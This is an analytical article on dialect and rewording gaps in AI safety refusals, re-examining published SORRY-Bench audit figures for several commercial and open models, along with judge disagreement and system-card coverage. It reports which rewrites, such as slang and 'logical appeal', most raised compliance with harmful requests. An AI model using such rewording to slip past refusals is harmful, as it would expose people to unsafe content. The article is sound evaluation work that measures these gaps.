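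A more cautious design would send the SAE version only to the moderation filter and let the chatbot read the original. A faulty conversion could then affect whether a message was blocked, but not how the chatbot understood it. For NSFW-T, the image-prompt filter that Kim and colleagues tested, perfect conversion would cut false alarms on harmless AAE prompts from 32.4% to the SAE rate of 15.6%. It would also lower the share of harmful AAE prompts caught, from 88.1% to 71.6%. A developer could restore the higher catch rate by filtering both versions and blocking a message if either was flagged, but AAE speakers would then face two chances of a false alarm on every message.

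## Whether frontier models still show a dialect gap

GPT-4o's 14-point gap was measured in 2024, and every model in that test is now out of date. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, November 2026) reran SORRY-Bench's 20 rewrites on 17 systems, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The results show that GPT-5.5's dialect gap is at most about 9 points. They don't usefully limit how large the gap could be in either Claude model, and they don't show whether any of the three models still has a gap.

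The paper is mainly about whether reasoning makes small open models less safe. It gives averages for groups of rewrites, with no separate figure for dialect. Dialect is in a group of six writing styles, along with slang, misspellings, technical terms, questions and role play. The table shows the share of requests each model complied with, according to SORRY-Bench's own judge.

| Model | Original requests | Average of six writing styles | Worst of all 20 rewrites |
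|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 19.3% | 26.1% (slang) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 19.9% | 57.6% (logical appeal) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 23.6% | 58.5% (logical appeal) |

The averages for the writing styles are 0.4 to 2.3 points above the rates for the original requests. Each difference has a margin of error of about 4 points, based on 440 requests per style and ignoring the pairing.

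### The cap on GPT-5.5's gap

GPT-5.5 complied with 17.0% of the original harmful requests and 26.1% of those rewritten in slang, its highest rate for any rewrite. Its dialect gap is therefore at most 9.1 points.

The true figure could be well below that, and a gap of zero or less would also fit the published averages. Without slang, the other five writing styles, including dialect, average 17.9% compliance, less than a point above the original requests. Dialect could still be at the cap if the remaining four styles averaged 15.9%, which is quite possible because turning commands into questions lowered compliance in six of the eight models in the 2024 test.

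The audit caps GPT-5.5's dialect gap at 9 points, below GPT-4o's 14, but it barely rules out an effect as strong as GPT-4o's because GPT-5.5 also started from a lower rate. Dialect multiplied GPT-4o's odds of complying by about 1.8. The same multiplication would raise GPT-5.5's rate from 17.0% to about 27%, only a point above the cap. Slang multiplied the odds by about 1.7 in both models, so its effect on the odds hasn't weakened. In 2024, the models that complied more when requests were rewritten in slang also tended to comply more when they were rewritten in dialect, which is some reason to expect a positive dialect gap in GPT-5.5.

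The cap also applies only to the rates that Latif and colleagues measured. The difference between slang and the original requests is about 40 of the 440 requests, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 14 points, so the dialect gap could exceed 9 points on another set of similar requests.

Missing replies add to the uncertainty. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 54 of the original requests, and OpenAI's systems blocked another 37. Latif and colleagues counted all 91 as safe. Some of the replies may be empty only because the model reached the limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) before writing an answer. If the same number of slang requests went unanswered, GPT-5.5 complied with 33.0% of the slang requests it answered and 21.5% of the originals it answered, which would raise the cap to about 11 points.

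### Why the Claude results give no tight cap

Both Claude models complied most often with "logical appeal", a rewrite that argues why the model should help. The same subtraction therefore puts the largest possible dialect gap at 39 points for Sonnet 5 and 35 points for Opus 4.8. Gaps that large are unlikely, because the averages for the writing styles barely rose.

Those averages can narrow the range a little. If m is the average change across the six writing styles, the dialect gap is

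G = 6m − (the sum of the other five changes)

For Sonnet 5, m is 1.7 points, so the dialect gap would be about 10 points if the changes from the other five styles cancelled out. For Opus 4.8, m is 0.4 points and the gap would be about 2. But the other changes may not cancel out. Either model could have a gap as large as GPT-4o's if the other five styles lowered compliance by an average of 0.8 points in Sonnet 5 or 2.3 points in Opus 4.8. In the 2024 test, the question style lowered compliance by as much as 13 points in one model, while technical terms raised it by at least 8 points in all eight models. If technical terms still raise compliance, the other four styles would have to lower it a lot to hide a large dialect gap, especially in Opus 4.8.

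The formula also multiplies any error in m by six, and m is imprecise. Latif and colleagues warn that the rates for the original requests may come from runs with different settings for generating or judging the replies. Even with identical settings, two runs of the open model OLMo 3 7B scored 14.2% and 14.7% on the original requests, a bigger difference than the change for Opus 4.8.

Latif and colleagues released their code and label records. If those records cover the rewrites, anyone could calculate each model's dialect rate, and these bounds would be unnecessary. The rates would still not be specific to any named variety of English.

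### How much of the compliance is harmful

Frontier models have surprisingly high compliance rates according to the SORRY-Bench judge. For the original requests, Latif and colleagues also report whether a general-purpose model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled the answers safe or unsafe.

| Model | Complied (SORRY-Bench judge) | Unsafe (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 4.8% |
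| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1% | 5.7% |

The small Qwen model looks safer than all three commercial models when the SORRY-Bench judge scores the responses, but slightly less safe when Haiku does. Much of the disagreement probably comes from requests such as the one for a lease contract, where SORRY-Bench counts an answer as compliance. The SORRY-Bench judge's false alarm rate of about 9% could explain some of the rest.

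Haiku was a stricter judge than two other general-purpose models. On a shared set of responses, it marked about 23% as unsafe, compared with 16% for a GPT model and 11% for Claude Opus. But Anthropic makes both Haiku and two of the commercial models in the audit, and none of these labels come from people.

Only the SORRY-Bench judge scored the answers to the rewritten requests. Haiku might have rated many of the 40 extra answers that GPT-5.5 gave to slang requests as safe, and the same is true of any extra answers to dialect requests.

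### Small open models, with and without reasoning

Writing style affected the small models without reasoning more than the commercial ones. The table includes the small models for which the paper gives an average over the six writing styles.

| Model | Reasoning | Original requests | Average of six writing styles | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 13.1% | 24.1% | +11.0 |
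| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 28.2% | 34.2% | +6.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 33.6% | 39.0% | +5.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 58.6% | 61.9% | +3.3 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | Yes | 83.0% | 87.7% | +4.7 |
| VibeThinker-3B after safety tuning | Yes | 19.0% | 17.6% | −1.4 |

The reasoning models changed less, but that doesn't mean that reasoning protects against rewording. VibeThinker-1.5B already complied with 83% of the original requests and had little room to rise. Reasoning itself made a bigger difference than writing style did. Qwen3 can run with its reasoning on or off, and turning it on raised compliance with the original requests by 14 to 22 points, depending on the size of the model. (By Haiku's labels, which also cover a second set of prompts, the increase was 2 to 9 points.)

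A reasoning model might restate a dialect request in SAE before deciding whether to refuse, which could narrow the gap. Testing this would require comparing the same model's harmful compliance rate on dialect requests with reasoning on and off. The paper reports Qwen3's average across the writing styles only for the 8B model with reasoning on.

The last row of the table is more encouraging. Latif and colleagues fine-tuned VibeThinker-3B on 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests, rewarding it for refusing the harmful ones and helping with the rest. During training, it also received an instruction to check whether each request was safe, which they removed for the test. Its compliance with the original requests fell from 38.5% to 19.0%, and its highest rate on any rewrite fell from 58.8% to 23.4%. The highest rate was again for slang, so the tuned model's dialect gap can't be much above 4 points.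 (The paper gives the rise for slang as 5.7 points, which doesn't match its own rates, and says so.)

A little safety training in ordinary English may therefore remain reasonably effective when requests are reworded, at least in one small model. However, Latif and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, which could also produce a small gap.

### What developers report about newer models

The audit does not cover Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, or Google's Gemini 4. Fable 5.2 came out on November 9 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

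Results for GPT-5.5 may not carry over to its successors, because refusals can change a great deal even between versions of one model. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). This version rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests all along, so someone testing only the finished product would not have noticed the difference. A dialect test of the finished product would have the same limitation, because it would measure the model and its filters together, and filters can react to dialect differently from the model.

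The available system cards, which are developers' safety reports, contain little about varieties of English. Anthropic lists no English dialects in its safety results for Claude Fable 5.1. For Claude Opus 5, it lists "multilingual" among the capability areas it tested, but a model that understands a harmful request may still comply with it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on challenging prompts, jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and alignment, but none of their headings mentions a language or dialect. A comparison could appear under a broader heading, though OpenAI reports separately on at least one group of users, those under 18. The card also has headings for the UK government's AI Security Institute's evaluations of alignment and of how well developers can monitor the model. The joint exercise by government safety bodies described earlier compared safety across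 languages, but it used English as the baseline for the others.

### Why tests of English and of other languages can both miss a gap

A test labelled "English" is usually written in SAE. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of open-weight models, used four benchmarks, all in English. It notes that models such as Qwen and DeepSeek might behave differently in their native languages, but it treats English as a single category. The benchmarks' categories of race, religion, gender and disability describe the people a prompt is about. A hateful request about Black Americans written in SAE therefore tests whether the model protects them as targets, but not how it responds to a user who writes in AAE.

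Adding some dialect prompts to an English test set would not help much in detecting a dialect gap if the developer reported only the overall compliance rate. Suppose a tenth of the English prompts were in Singlish and the model had a 10-point dialect gap. Its compliance rate for English would rise by 1 point. If the developer then averaged English with six other languages, the published figure would rise by 0.14 points.

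Tests in other languages have a different weakness, because a model can respond to a foreign language and to a dialect in opposite ways. In the 2026 audit, the commercial models complied less often when the requests were in another language. Averaged over SORRY-Bench's five translations, GPT-5.5's compliance rate fell from 17.0% to 9.8%, Sonnet 5's from 18.2% to 9.1%, and Opus 4.8's from 23.2% to 7.1%. These models' average compliance rose slightly with the English writing styles, but a developer who tested only translations would conclude that they become safer as requests move away from SAE. Some of the fall may be an artefact, because Latif and colleagues translated the replies back into English with a small model that processed only the first 3,000 characters of each.

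In the Nigerian study by Anyanwu and colleagues, Qwen3 32B gave more harmful content in Pidgin than in English but almost none in Yoruba. A test of only English and Yoruba would have missed the increase in Pidgin.

Counting refusals may also be a good measure of harm in one variety and a poor one in another. Anyanwu and colleagues compared refusal rates with harm rates across their six models. In Pidgin, models that refused more were almost always less harmful (a correlation of −0.97), and the pattern was nearly as strong in English (−0.84). It was much weaker in Yoruba (−0.41), because some models neither refused the requests nor understood them. Six models are too few for precise correlations, but the difference suggests that a method developed for unfamiliar languages may not suit dialects, and vice versa.

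A single English baseline can mislead even in a study designed for speakers of other languages. Faruna defines a measure of how far a model's safety behaviour in a West African language drifts from its behaviour in English. For many Nigerians, the practical alternative to writing in Yoruba is Nigerian English. If a model refused fewer requests in Nigerian English than in SAE, the drift from SAE would overstate how much safety those users lose by switching to Yoruba. It also wouldn't show that they were less protected than SAE users in both languages.

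Anyanwu and colleagues recommend that Nigerian policymakers require a safety assessment for each language before a model is deployed. Unless the rules listed Nigerian English separately, a developer could meet that requirement by testing in English, Yoruba and Pidgin, without testing in Nigerian English.
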